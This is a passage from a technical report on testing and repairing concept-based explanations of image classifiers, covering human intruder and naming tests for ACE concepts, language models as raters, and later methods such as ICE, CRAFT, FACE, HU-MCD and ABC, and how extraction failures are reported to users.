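People can beat chance even when the examples are almost uninformative. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) examined a related task. Participants see images that strongly activate a feature of a network and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images belongs with the first group. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry little information about the feature. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another.

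Participants could apparently rule out the wrong answer by working out what the feature was not. Correcting for this reversed an earlier ranking of two networks, because the first had scored 83% and the second 80%, but the second was further above its own baseline. Intruder tests may have a similar problem, because an unusually bright or detailed segment attracts attention whatever surrounds it. The remedy is to add control questions, in which five random segments of the class surround one segment from a concept, and use the score on them as the baseline.

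### A less favourable study of ACE

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) obtained much lower ratings for ACE in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*. They compared ACE with six part-prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its regions with stored regions of training images. All seven methods used a ResNet-18 network and photographs of birds, of cars, or of cats, dogs and their wild relatives.

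The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To take part, they had to answer seven practice questions correctly. Each batch of ten questions contained two with known answers, and the researchers excluded workers who failed these. In the first experiment, raters saw two marked patches from different methods and chose the more interpretable one. In the second, they saw two pairs of patches and chose the pair that was more conceptually similar. For ACE, both patches in a pair came from the same concept, so this experiment tested coherency. Davoodi and colleagues then repeated both experiments with new images and two more options, "both" and "none".

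| Question | ACE | Best method | ACE's rank among seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patch is more interpretable? | 38% | 73% | Last |
| The same, with "both" and "none" allowed | 53% | 95% | Sixth |
| Which pair is more similar? | 23% | 72% | Last |
| The same, with "both" and "none" allowed | 31% | 43% | Last |

The interpretability ratings partly measure whether a patch identifies the subject, rather than whether it is meaningful. Raters judged whether they would accept a patch as a reason for calling the image a bird or a car, and their instructions defined a good patch as one that shows only relevant, identifying parts of the subject. A patch that clearly shows sky would fail, although it is meaningful by the definition used here and the network may rely on it.

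The similarity results are harder to dismiss, because raters accepted only 31% of the pairs that ACE had grouped together. The task was hard, since two patches give a rater less to go on than five, and even the best method reached only 43%. ACE's rank isn't a fair comparison either, because the other methods' pairs consisted of a stored region and its match in a new image. Still, 31% is so far below the 99% intruder score that a high intruder score doesn't guarantee that any two examples will look alike to people. Like Ghorbani and colleagues, Davoodi and colleagues pooled the classes, so their main results don't show which classes did badly.

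### A test for one class

Testing every concept of a single class is feasible. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) did this for concepts extracted from text, with an intruder question for every concept and four examples per question. Colin and colleagues found in a pilot that, for comparing whole networks, testing more features is more useful than collecting more answers about each. For judging one class, collecting more answers about each concept matters more, because each concept must be judged separately.

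The following procedure uses ten raters per concept:

1. Before anyone looks at the concepts, a person who knows the class writes down the features that distinguish it from similar classes.
2. For every concept that survives ACE's filter, each rater sees five of its segments and one from another concept of the same class. Every rater gets a fresh random draw, so one unusually easy set affects only one answer.
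3. All six segments come from the same segmentation resolution. Otherwise, a small segment that ACE has enlarged may stand out because it is blurred.
4. In a separate question without an intruder, each rater describes the concept in one word.
5. Three or four control questions, built as described above, measure how often raters find an intruder among random segments.

Mixing in questions about a second class helps keep raters from learning the whole set of concepts as they go. Paulo and Belrose shuffled their questions for a similar reason.

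Some raters will have to be excluded. Colin and colleagues kept 377 of about 440 participants after removing those who failed the practice questions, missed an attention check or took an unusual amount of time. At that rate, about 10 of 12 recruits would remain. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes, so recruiting 12 people to test a class with a dozen concepts might cost about $35 plus fees.

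The results also depend on which segments people are shown. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, which used text, people found 78% of intruders when the examples were those that activated a feature most strongly, but 65% when they came from the full range of activation strengths. A test of ACE could use the 40 segments kept in each cluster, to assess what users see, or sample the full cluster, to check whether the concept describes everything ACE assigned to it.

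#### How many correct answers are enough

With six options, the chance that five or more of ten raters find the intruder by guessing is 0.015. Five correct answers are therefore statistically significant, but they are weak evidence that the concept is coherent, since half the raters couldn't tell the intruder from the concept. The table shows how often a concept would pass at different thresholds, depending on what share of all people would find its intruder.

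| Share of people who would find the intruder | Passes with 5 of 10 | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (guessing) | 1.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 62% | 5% | 1% |
| 70% | 95% | 38% | 15% |
| 90% | over 99% | 93% | 74% |

Eight correct answers out of ten is a sensible threshold. It rejects 95% of the concepts that only half of people can follow and accepts 93% of those that nine in ten can follow. A threshold of nine would reject a quarter of the concepts that nine in ten can follow. Requiring eight rather than five also reduces the risk of accepting a meaningless concept because its intruders are easy to spot. If the control questions show that raters find 30% of intruders without seeing any concept, a meaningless concept has a 15% chance of reaching five correct answers but only a 0.2% chance of reaching eight.

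A concept with six or seven correct answers is worth testing with a second group of ten raters, and passes if at least 16 of the 20 answers are correct. For a concept that 90% of people can follow, this raises the pass rate from 93% to 98%. It hardly changes the rate for a concept that only half can follow.

For naming, a reasonable threshold is that seven of ten raters use the same word or a synonym, with the rules for synonyms fixed before anyone reads the answers. This is stricter than ACE's average of 56%, but a bare majority would leave almost half of the users with a different idea of the concept. If a concept passes the intruder test but fails on naming, the raters' answers often help explain why. If they are split between "bike" and "wheel", it makes sense to show the segment in its original photograph. If they give ten unrelated words, they can probably see a pattern but have no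 name for it.

The class fails if more than half of its concepts fail either test, or if the concepts shown to users omit a feature from step 1 that the classifier uses. Retouching the feature out of some photographs, as suggested for the pinholes, can show whether the classifier uses it.

#### Asking raters how sure they are

Asking people whether a concept seems clear is a risky substitute for these tasks. Colin and colleagues had participants describe features of six vision transformers and rate their own confidence. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but those features ranked last for agreement between descriptions and second to last for how well the descriptions fitted the images.

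Their study also included a task that could supplement naming. Participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image, and the researchers compared the click with a map of where the network responded. For ACE, a rater could study a concept's examples and then click where they expect it in a new photograph of the class. If the clicks land on segments that ACE assigns to the same concept, the rater has understood it well enough to recognise it elsewhere. This would catch cases where everyone agrees on the wrong name.

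### Expert and lay raters

Machine-learning experts in the *CRAFT* study found the intruder nine percentage points more often than laypeople did. Both groups were unpaid volunteers. Familiarity with this kind of image apparently helps, so a research team that tests concepts on its own colleagues may overestimate how clear the concepts are to other people.

Splitting the concepts into narrower ones raised accuracy from 61% to 67% for laypeople and from 70% to 75% for experts, but only the gain for laypeople was statistically significant. With 36 and 37 participants in the two groups, the study can't show that they benefit differently.

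Expertise should matter most when people name the concepts. An intruder test only requires them to see a difference, so a layperson may well pick out the odd patch of skin tissue without knowing what any of the patches show. If laypeople and pathologists both scored high on the intruder test for such a specialised class, but only the pathologists agreed on names, the concepts would be coherent but meaningful only to specialists.

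Raters should therefore resemble the people who will read the explanation. For everyday objects, they need less knowledge than the classifier's labels might suggest. Davoodi and colleagues required raters to know what a bird is, but not to tell 200 species apart. They criticise an earlier study for having participants rate bird concepts by species label without checking that they knew the species. But judging whether a telling feature is missing always requires someone who knows the class.

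### Language models as raters

Automated raters make it practical to test every concept of every class, but the evidence on how well they match people is mixed. Paulo and Belrose made the closest comparison with people on the same intruder test, using text. They answered questions about 56 features of a small language model themselves, then gave the same kind of questions to several larger models. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, correlated with theirs at 0.84 across features, where 1 would be perfect. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69.

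The model mostly rated features as less interpretable than people did, so it was not finding patterns that people couldn't see. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse. It found only 27% of intruders, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing, and its correlation with people was 0.64. A method that needs less computation, comparing the examples' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content), had a correlation of only 0.48.

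Results with images are less consistent. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how image generators work, compared a vision-language model with human annotators. In four of the five experiments that had three annotators, the model agreed with each person about as often as two people agreed with each other. In the fifth, its agreement was 0.49, compared with 0.79 between people. Annotators no longer recognised a baseball bat in 114 stick-like objects, but the model labelled 53 of them as clear bats. In a test of concepts, a rater that mistakes vague shapes for the expected object would pass concepts that people can't recognise. Withholding the class name from automated raters may reduce this risk.

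*LatentLens* (2026) describes a similar tendency in GPT-5, which judged whether words fitted a marked region of an image. It rated single words more reliably than full sentences, where it more often made associations that might not exist. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), a language model and three researchers scored explanations of image classifications on nine scales. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the researchers' average exceeded 0.60 on six scales and was lower on the other three. The paper calls the results on those six scales strong alignment, but they are well below the agreement on the text intruder test.

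Computed measures need the same caution. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared people's judgements with computed measures of how clear a concept is and how similar it is to other concepts. How well the similarity measure agreed with people depended on which network supplied the embeddings, and more recent, more capable versions of CLIP agreed more closely.

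In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) score concepts for consistency automatically and use an automated agent to name them. They still want a person to check the names, partly because a well-named concept may track a spurious correlation, and they call verifying such names an open problem. Their method selects a small set of concepts for each task, which makes a human check practical.

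For a large classifier, a vision-language model can run the intruder test on every class, with perhaps 50 random draws per concept, and people can then test the lowest-scoring classes. They should also test a few high-scoring classes because the model may pass concepts that people would reject, as the baseball bats suggest. Comparing the model's pass and fail verdicts with people's for each concept is more informative than a correlation, which can be high even if the model is consistently too generous.

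## Whether later extraction methods repair the failing classes

ACE's failures come from different steps of the extraction, so a newer method may repair one kind of class but not another. Since 2019, researchers have changed how concepts are separated from one another, how they are named and which image regions they come from. Most report averages over ten or twenty classes, and only a few results concern a single class.

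### Factorising the activations

ACE assigns each segment to one cluster, so a segment that shows a tyre and some grass has to count as one or the other. Matrix factorisation removes this restriction. It arranges the activations in a table A, with one row per image region and one column per activation, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a concept, written as a direction in activation space. Each row of U lists how much of each concept a region contains. Most of the methods below use non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so concepts cannot cancel each other out.

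Suppose a layer had three activations, and W contained the concepts "tyre" (2, 0, 1) and "grass" (0, 3, 1). The table shows three regions:

| Region | Row of U (tyre, grass) | Row of A |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre | (1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Grass | (0, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |
| Tyre on grass | (1, 1) | (2, 3, 2) |

The mixed region is the sum of the two concepts. K-means would put it with the grass, because its distance is 2.2 from the grass and 3.2 from the tyre.

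In 2020, Zhang and colleagues built this idea into a method called Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE). ICE runs whole images through the network instead of cutting out segments, so it needs no grey padding or enlargement. It treats each position in the last convolutional layer as a row of A. All rows share the same columns, wherever they come from in the image, so a tyre on the left and a tyre on the right produce similar rows, and the position fault that Sauter and colleagues found should not arise. *CRAFT* objects that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as separate concepts, but this seems inconsistent with how ICE arranges the table.

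Using the last convolutional layer also lets ICE calculate a concept's effect on the class score exactly in many networks. In these networks, only an averaging step and one linear layer follow that layer, so a concept has the same effect in every image. The calculation doesn't need the random comparison images that make TCAV scores unstable.

#### The comparison with clustering

Because UW has the same form as A, the rest of the network can make a prediction from it. Zhang and colleagues used this to measure how much information the concepts lose, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 species of birds. Clustering lost the most, and principal component analysis (PCA), a factorisation that allows negative numbers, lost the least. Non-negative factorisation lost slightly more than PCA. With 30 or more concepts, predicting from either factorisation lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

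The concepts were then tested on 157 people. Each question showed an image with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class, and participants chose the concept that matched the region. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Network and images | Non-negative factorisation | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
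| ResNet-50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

Non-negative factorisation scored highest in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. With nine groups of about 17 people each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. People also didn't agree with each other significantly more when describing concepts from factorisation than when describing concepts from clustering.

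The clustering in this study was K-means applied to the same layer, without ACE's segments, so the results compare two ways of grouping activations and don't show how much ICE gains by dropping the segments. The questions were also fairly easy, because each highlighted image came from the 10% with the strongest responses to the concept. There was only one question per class, so the study can't show whether factorisation repaired any particular class.

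The PCA results matter for every method that aims to reconstruct activations accurately, because PCA reconstructed them most accurately of the three methods but produced the least recognisable concepts. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, participants matched 38% of the PCA concepts correctly but reported 78% confidence, about the same as for the other two methods.

### Splitting mixed concepts into sub-concepts

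Factorisation can still return a concept whose examples have no clear theme. *CRAFT* (2023) attributes some of these cases to the choice of layer. The activations of images in the same class become increasingly alike towards the end of a network, because the network only has to distinguish that class from the others. Features that were distinct in an earlier layer may have merged in a later one.

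The remedy is to factorise twice:

1. Take square crops from images of the class, compute their activations at a late layer and factorise them.
2. For a concept that is hard to understand, keep the 10% of crops that contain the most of it.
3. Compute the activations of those crops at an earlier layer and factorise again, which gives the sub-concepts.

The crops also avoid grey padding. Networks are often trained on crops, so a crop resembles their training images more than a segment on a grey background does. Each crop must be enlarged to the network's standard input size. If all crops start at the same size, they are all enlarged by the same factor, so a large hole stays larger than a small pore.

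*CRAFT* also differs from ACE in using the images that the network assigns to the class, whatever their labels. In the "tiger cat" example, it would have excluded the mislabelled tigers that GoogleNet correctly classified as tigers. It keeps images that the network wrongly assigns to the class, which may reveal what causes the errors.

#### Evidence that splitting helps

In the intruder test, splitting concepts into sub-concepts helped laypeople a little, but the gain for experts wasn't statistically significant. In a second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fitted better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76% of the time and laypeople 75%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

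This shows that the sub-concepts are tighter groups, but not that people can understand them. For example, a sub-concept made up of the darker crops would also fit a dark crop better than the whole concept does. The intruder test is more relevant, and laypeople still missed a third of the intruders after the split. Anyone who splits a concept should therefore test the parts again.

Splitting a concept can't recover a missing feature, because the second factorisation only uses that concept's crops. If no crop in a plain concrete concept contains a crack, none of its sub-concepts will show one. Splitting can also produce new duplicates, such as three kinds of grass.

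#### A different importance score

*CRAFT* replaces the TCAV score with the total Sobol index, which measures how much of the variation in the class score depends on a concept. The method multiplies each concept's amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activations and records the class score Y. If M_i is the random multiplier of concept i, and M_rest stands for all the others, then

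S_i = E[Var(Y | M_rest)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept i is free to vary.

Suppose the class score is Y = 3M₁ + M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the multipliers on two concepts. Each multiplier has a variance of 1/12, so the first concept contributes 9/12 to the variance of the score and the second contributes 1/12. Their Sobol indices, which are their shares of the total variance, are 0.9 and 0.1. TCAV would give both concepts 1.0, because more of either one always raises the score. In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of Sobol index lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

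The index does not show whether a concept counts for or against the class. If the class score were Y = 3M₁ − M₂, the indices would still be 0.9 and 0.1, although the second concept now lowers the score. The direction of the effect is worth recording separately, especially for classes that depend on the absence of something.

### Whether the concepts preserve the prediction

ICE and *CRAFT* choose their concepts to reproduce the activations, but a good reproduction can still change the prediction. *FACE* (October 2025) tested this class by class. It took images that a ResNet-34 network classified correctly, replaced their activations with the reconstruction from 25 concepts, and ran the network again. With the concepts from *CRAFT*, the network recognised only 40% of the "Train" images. It also lost accuracy in some classes with the concepts from ICE.

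A small reconstruction error can change the predicted class if it affects a decisive feature. Suppose the last layer has three activations, and the third responds to rails. The score for "train" is the first activation plus 20 times the third, and the score for "bus" is the first plus half the second. An image with the activations (10, 8, 0.5) scores 20 for "train" and 14 for "bus". If the reconstruction is (10, 8, 0), the squared error is only 0.25, but "train" now scores 10 and "bus" still scores 14.

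Small, rare features are the most likely to disappear this way. Factorisation reduces its error most by reproducing activations that are large and vary a lot, so it may assign several concepts to a large patch of wall before it assigns one to a thin crack.

#### The added constraint

*FACE* adds a penalty for changing the prediction. It looks for the U and W that minimise

½‖A − UW‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

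The first part is the reconstruction error. In the second, p contains the class probabilities the network computes from the original activations, and q contains those it computes from the reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

*FACE* reports keeping 100% of the predictions in every class tested, including "Train". The result is useful, but the evidence that the penalty produced it is weak. The penalty's weight, λ, was 0.00001 for ImageNet and the collection that contains "Train". In an appendix, the divergence on ImageNet is 0.302 both at this setting and at λ = 10⁻²⁵, where the penalty is practically absent. At λ = 0.1, the divergence rose to 0.420, although a heavier penalty should have reduced it.

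The starting values of U and W may explain more of the improvement than the penalty does. For the class "Golf", replacing random starting values with values calculated from the activations reduced the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised the score for removing important concepts from 0.39 to 0.92. Another comparison does favour the penalty, since replacing it with a different one lowered the scores somewhat. A run with λ set to exactly 0 and everything else unchanged would settle which matters more.

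A reconstruction can also keep the predicted class while changing the class probabilities. At the setting used for ImageNet, the absolute differences between the original and reconstructed probabilities added up to 0.53 on average. Half of that, about 27% of the total probability, moved from some classes to others.

The test is useful with any factorisation method. It needs no participants, and for a class of 1,500 images, *FACE* took about half a minute on an older graphics card. If only 40% of the predictions stay the same, the concepts leave out something the network's predictions depend on. The test is worth repeating with only the concepts that users will see, because 25 concepts may preserve a prediction that the top four don't.

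#### Why a faithful reconstruction can be meaningless

Preserving the predictions isn't enough. If a method returned one concept for each activation in the layer, the reconstruction would be perfect and every prediction would stay the same. But the explanation would consist of hundreds of raw activations, many of which respond to several unrelated things. The PCA concepts have the same problem in practice.

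*FACE* didn't include a user study and acknowledges that it is unknown how the penalty affects people's understanding. Its results for "Gray hair", a class of celebrity photographs, show why such a study matters. The top concept from *CRAFT* showed hair, the one from ICE showed foreheads, and the one from *FACE* showed other parts of the face. The paper concludes that the network relies on facial features. That may be true, perhaps because grey-haired people tend to be older, but someone who sees only patches of faces might not guess what they have in common. Recolouring the hair in some of the photographs would show whether the network uses it.

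### Better image regions

Changing how activations are grouped does little for a class whose regions are poor to begin with. Three methods choose the regions differently.

#### Squares at the original scale

SPACE, the method that Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared with ACE, repeats each square like a tile until it fills the network's input, then clusters the results. It doesn't enlarge the squares, so a large hole stays larger than a small one. Clusters can't form around outlines because all the squares have the same one.

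SPACE has the best class-level evidence of any method here for small features, including the pinholes that ACE missed in the metal castings. But on leather, most of the concepts it extracted from one network failed, and the number that failed depended on the size of the squares. The squares have to suit the size of the feature, because much larger ones contain mostly background and much smaller ones cut the feature into pieces. A network trained on photographs may also react to the regular pattern and visible seams that tiling creates.

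#### Regions from a segmentation network

In 2025, *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* introduced HU-MCD, which replaces SLIC with the Segment Anything Model (SAM). SAM learned from outlines that people drew or checked, so its regions usually follow whole objects or recognisable parts.

HU-MCD also avoids the grey padding. It passes the image through the network with a mask and, from the second layer on, discards the values that depend only on what the mask covers. The first layer still processes a narrow band around the region, because a tyre cut out exactly at its edge would lose its round shape. For regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks the mask slightly, so that a region of background doesn't reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

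Each HU-MCD concept is a set of directions, so its examples can vary somewhat. The method splits the class score into contributions from the concepts and a remainder that none of them covers, and the paper calls the concepts' share completeness. In the paper's illustration, completeness is 0.66, so about a third of the class score comes from outside the concepts. ACE provides no such indication that a feature is missing. High completeness doesn't guarantee that people can recognise the concepts, however.

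Forty-one people compared HU-MCD with ACE and with MCD, the earlier method it builds on. The main task was similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used, with five concepts to choose from. Participants also marked the concepts they recognised and described them in one or two words.

| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region matched to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
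| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61% | 38% | 38% |

The last row excludes concepts that a participant gave the same description, which partly corrects for duplicates. MCD lost the most from this correction because its concepts for a class often looked alike.

The HU-MCD study is the clearest evidence that better regions make concepts more understandable, but HU-MCD also changed the masking and the clustering, and the study didn't test these changes separately. Participants still did not recognise a third of HU-MCD's concepts, although the paper calls incoherent concepts infrequent.

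The ten classes were also favourable. They included zebra, golden retriever, airliner and police van, all of which contain a prominent object with distinct parts, and the paper doesn't report results for each class. Outlining a zebra more accurately is weak evidence that the method would do the same for cracks or skin tissue. Small defects are a particular concern because HU-MCD is set to ignore regions that cover less than 1% of the image. The pinhole in the earlier example covered 0.1%, so it could never become a concept of its own.

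#### Regions where the network responds

SLIC and SAM both divide an image without regard to the classifier. In 2026, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, proposed choosing regions by where the network responds. Their method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), works as follows:

1. Group the detectors of the last convolutional layer that respond to the same parts of an image, which gives three to eight maps per image.
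2. From each map, choose one segment that covers the most active area, and crop the photograph to a rectangle around it.
3. Factorise the crops' activations several times, with different numbers of concepts, and keep the result whose concepts are most coherent on average.
4. Discard concepts whose examples have an average similarity below 0.5, and optionally merge concepts whose directions have a similarity above 0.85.

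The method doesn't stretch the crops into squares, because the convolutional part of the network can process rectangles of any size. This should prevent tall and wide pictures of the same thing from ending up in different concepts.

Unlike most papers, this one shows what the clean-up removed in particular classes. For "volcano" on a VGG-16 network, the clean-up discarded one concept whose examples had no obvious theme and merged two that both showed clouds and smoke. For "pineapple" on ResNet-50, it discarded one muddled concept and flagged three similar concepts of the fruit's skin. It rated two concepts of different leaves as similar to each other but distinct from the skin. In these cases, the automatic measures led to the same choices a person would probably have made.

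In a user study, 216 scored participants saw an image and chose the matching concept from three. They were correct 95% of the time for ABC and 69% for *CRAFT*, while random guessing would give 33%. Machine-learning experts and other participants did about equally well.

The large difference is partly due to the clean-up. ABC removed its least coherent concepts and merged near-duplicates before participants saw them, while *CRAFT* returned its default of ten concepts. Two similar concepts make a question harder, and a participant who chose both received only half a point. Bianchi and colleagues mention duplicates as a likely reason. Applying the same clean-up to the concepts from *CRAFT* would show how much the new regions contribute.

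The clean-up also relies on the network's measure of similarity, so it can detect examples that the network represents differently, but not examples that look unrelated to people and that the network represents similarly, such as the melanoma images with similar staining. The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.85 were set by hand. A discarded concept may still affect the prediction, so anyone using ABC should calculate a concept's importance before discarding it.

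Choosing regions by the network's response could help with small features, since a pinhole that the network relies on should produce a response. But maps from the last convolutional layer are coarse. Bianchi and colleagues also tested only ordinary ImageNet classes, with 500 images each. No one has yet tested whether ABC finds defects in 22 photographs of metal nuts.

### Sparse autoencoders and concepts with names

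A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few concepts from a very large set. Its encoder turns the activations a into a list of concept strengths z, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

z = max(0, Ea + b) and a ≈ Dz

Training fits E, b and D by penalising both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths in z, so most strengths are 0 for any one image. Each column of D is a concept. A factorisation of one class might return 25 concepts, while an autoencoder might learn 10,000 from all classes together. Rare features and features shared between classes therefore have a better chance of getting their own concepts.

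The concepts can change from one training run to the next. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues found that autoencoders for the same vision model could learn sharply different concepts, and they proposed making the concepts more stable by tying them to combinations of real data points. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders for the same language model shared about 30% of their features when only their random starting values differed. A feature that appears in a single run may still be real, since its absence from another run is weak evidence against it.

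A readable concept also isn't proof that the network has learned it. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the features scored about as well on automated ratings of interpretability as those from trained models. Their result is for text, but the same could happen with images. Blue patches resemble one another before any training, so even an untrained classifier could yield a neat "sky" concept. Extracting concepts from a copy of the classifier with random weights is a useful control for any method in this report. If the same concept appears there, its clarity comes from the photographs and isn't evidence of what the classifier learned.

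#### When the name is wrong

Some methods label concepts automatically. Discover-then-Name trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and names each concept with the word whose direction in CLIP is closest to the concept's own. A 2025 replication found that many concepts didn't match their names. The closest word in a vocabulary can still be a poor description, and readers who see only the name may not notice that a concept is incoherent, which a row of images would have shown.

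Even a person can choose the wrong name for a concept. Bianchi and colleagues describe a photograph of a volcano that VGG-16 classified as a traffic light. The example images for the most influential concept showed traffic lights hanging from cables, so most people would name it "traffic light", but in the volcano photograph it responded to power cables. Checking where a concept responds in new images can reveal such mistakes.

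Another approach would be to have a language model propose concepts for a class and then reject those that are too abstract, ambiguous or rare. Publishing the rejected concepts would show readers what the explanation leaves out. However, setting a minimum frequency would have the same drawback as ACE's filter. For example, a minimum of 15% of the class's images would remove a defect that appears in 10% of them, even if the defect decided the prediction every time it appeared.

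### Choosing a method for a failing class

The table matches each fault with the method that addresses it most directly.

| Problem with the class | What to try first | Evidence so far | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The telling feature is small, or its size matters | SPACE, with several sizes of square | Class-level results on industrial photographs, from the method's own developers | Most concepts for leather still missed the mark |
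| Segments are fragments that nobody can name | HU-MCD | Higher scores than ACE in a study with 41 people | A third of concepts unrecognised; regions under 1% of the image ignored |
| Clusters form around outlines or grey padding | Crops, as in *CRAFT*, or HU-MCD's masking | Follows from how the methods work | Crops may contain several things |
| Regions contain more than one thing | Non-negative factorisation | Significantly better than clustering in one of three settings | Mixed concepts are still possible |
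| One concept mixes several features | Sub-concepts, as in *CRAFT* | A small gain in the intruder test | Some parts may be no clearer than the whole |
| The same concept appears several times | ABC's merging step | Examples from single classes; a user study that also tested other changes | Thresholds need setting by hand |
| The concepts don't preserve the prediction | *FACE*, or better starting values | 100% of predictions kept in the classes tested | No test of whether people understand the concepts |

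These repairs can conflict. Merging similar concepts may remove the only difference between a malamute and a husky, and splitting a concept may create the duplicates that merging is meant to remove. It is best to make one change at a time and run the same intruder and naming tests after each.

For several kinds of class, including those defined by position, none of these methods has been shown to help. *CRAFT* can map where a concept appears in an image, which ACE's crops do not show, but it averages the activations over all positions before it extracts the concepts, so tumour cells in the centre of a tile and at its edge would still form one concept. Classes defined by the number or arrangement of objects present the same difficulty, because every method here starts from separate regions or positions.

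Later extraction methods do not make classes defined by an absence easier to explain. A more accurate outline of healthy tissue still shows only healthy tissue, so the explanation has to use concepts from the opposite class. For similar classes such as the malamute and the husky, the contrastive concepts of Herdt and Otero Baguer are the most promising option, though only one successful case has been reported.

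Very small datasets also remain a problem. HU-MCD used 400 images per class, ABC used 500 and *FACE* at least 1,000, and *CRAFT* warns that scarce data may make its explanations worse. Neither *FACE* nor ABC currently works on vision transformers. When a suspected feature is easy to edit, changing it in a few dozen photographs and measuring the effect on the class score will often reveal more about a failing class than another extraction method would.

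## Why users need to see the failures, and how to report them

No extraction method explains every class. Showing users only the successful classes makes a presentation cleaner, but it leaves them with little reason to suspect the extraction when a concept looks odd. An odd concept can mean either that the extraction went wrong or that the network relies on something odd.

### A bad explanation can look like a strange model

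In the early version of the ACE paper, Ghorbani and colleagues report that for the European gallinule, a water bird, grass in the background had a TCAV score of 0.73, while parts of the bird scored only 0.46. They conclude that the classifier might not detect the bird robustly and that photographs with more varied backgrounds might help. Later they use the gallinule as an example of imperfect segmentation, saying the class would have benefited from a segment showing the whole bird.

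The two readings call for different remedies. If the network relies on grass, someone has to find photographs of gallinules in other places. If ACE cut the bird into fragments that the network could not recognise, the low score is weak evidence about the bird, and the obvious next step is to try a coarser segmentation. Ghorbani and colleagues could consider both readings because they knew how ACE goes wrong. A user who sees only the two scores would probably conclude that the network relies on grass.

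Users may also see a theme where there is none. People told that five pictures share a concept will look for one and can be confident in a wrong answer, as participants were in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. These results suggest that people over-trust visual explanations, but the studies measured confidence and don't show that anyone acted on a bad explanation. *CRAFT* acknowledges that hard-to-label concepts might encourage confirmation bias.

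The NeurIPS reviewer who warned Ghorbani and colleagues about garbage segments thought nobody could debug a model with bad concepts. That goes too far, since an engineer who recognises a meaningless concept can ignore it and test the model by editing photographs instead. The objection is more convincing for people who don't recognise the concept as meaningless, because they may try to correct a fault that the model doesn't have. It is therefore a better argument for labelling bad concepts than for giving up automatic extraction.

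The main reply is that even a flawed automatic method finds things that people would not think to test. Besides the basketball jerseys, the early version of the paper lists two backgrounds that affect the network's predictions: the wooden floor for "basketball" and the reef behind the lionfish.

This reply works if users treat concepts as leads to check, because a false lead wastes some time but a true one may expose a bias that would otherwise have stayed in the model. It doesn't work for users who want reassurance, because ACE can miss a feature entirely, as it did in some runs on the metal nuts. An explanation that shows no problem is therefore weak evidence that there is none. A buyer or regulator who relies on the explanation for reassurance has the most to gain from knowing how often the extraction fails.

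### What the ACE paper showed and left out

The published ACE paper mentions failed concepts in one sentence of its main text and describes them in a short appendix, but does not list the classes in which they occurred. Its gallery covers 12 of the 100 classes and shows four of the five highest-scoring concepts for each. The researchers found no incoherent concept in any class's top five, so the gallery could not have shown one, whichever classes it covered.

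The early version was more open than the published one. For each class in its main figure, Ghorbani and colleagues showed the lowest-scoring concept next to four high-scoring ones, and they used an asterisk to mark concepts that had failed the significance test. They also showed the inconsistent concepts and the three ocean surfaces in a figure in the main text, while the published version shows them in the appendix.

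The two versions differ most in how they report the collages of scattered concepts. The early version names police van, bullet train and jinrikisha (a rickshaw) as classes whose collages the network almost never recognised, and it prints examples of failed collages. The published version names none of the low-scoring classes and shows only successful collages.

This matters for the police van, whose tyres and logo are among the published paper's examples of important concepts. Readers of the early version could learn that these pieces were apparently not enough for the network to recognise a van. The procedure may have changed between the two versions, so the police van's result might have been better in the later test, but the published paper doesn't report it.

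It is unclear why the failures became less prominent. None of the three reviewers asks for their removal in the published reviews. All three mention a list of properties that concepts should have, which is not in the early version, so the paper had already changed considerably before they read it. Lack of space is a plausible reason for moving the failures to an appendix, but readers who look only at the main figures will miss them there.

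Software can also hide failures. ConceptExplainer, which Huang and colleagues built for people without expertise in AI, removes concepts that fail a significance test before users see them. This reduces clutter, but a class that loses most of its concepts can then look like one that never had many. Showing the number of removed concepts, with a link to their examples, would prevent this misunderstanding without filling the screen.

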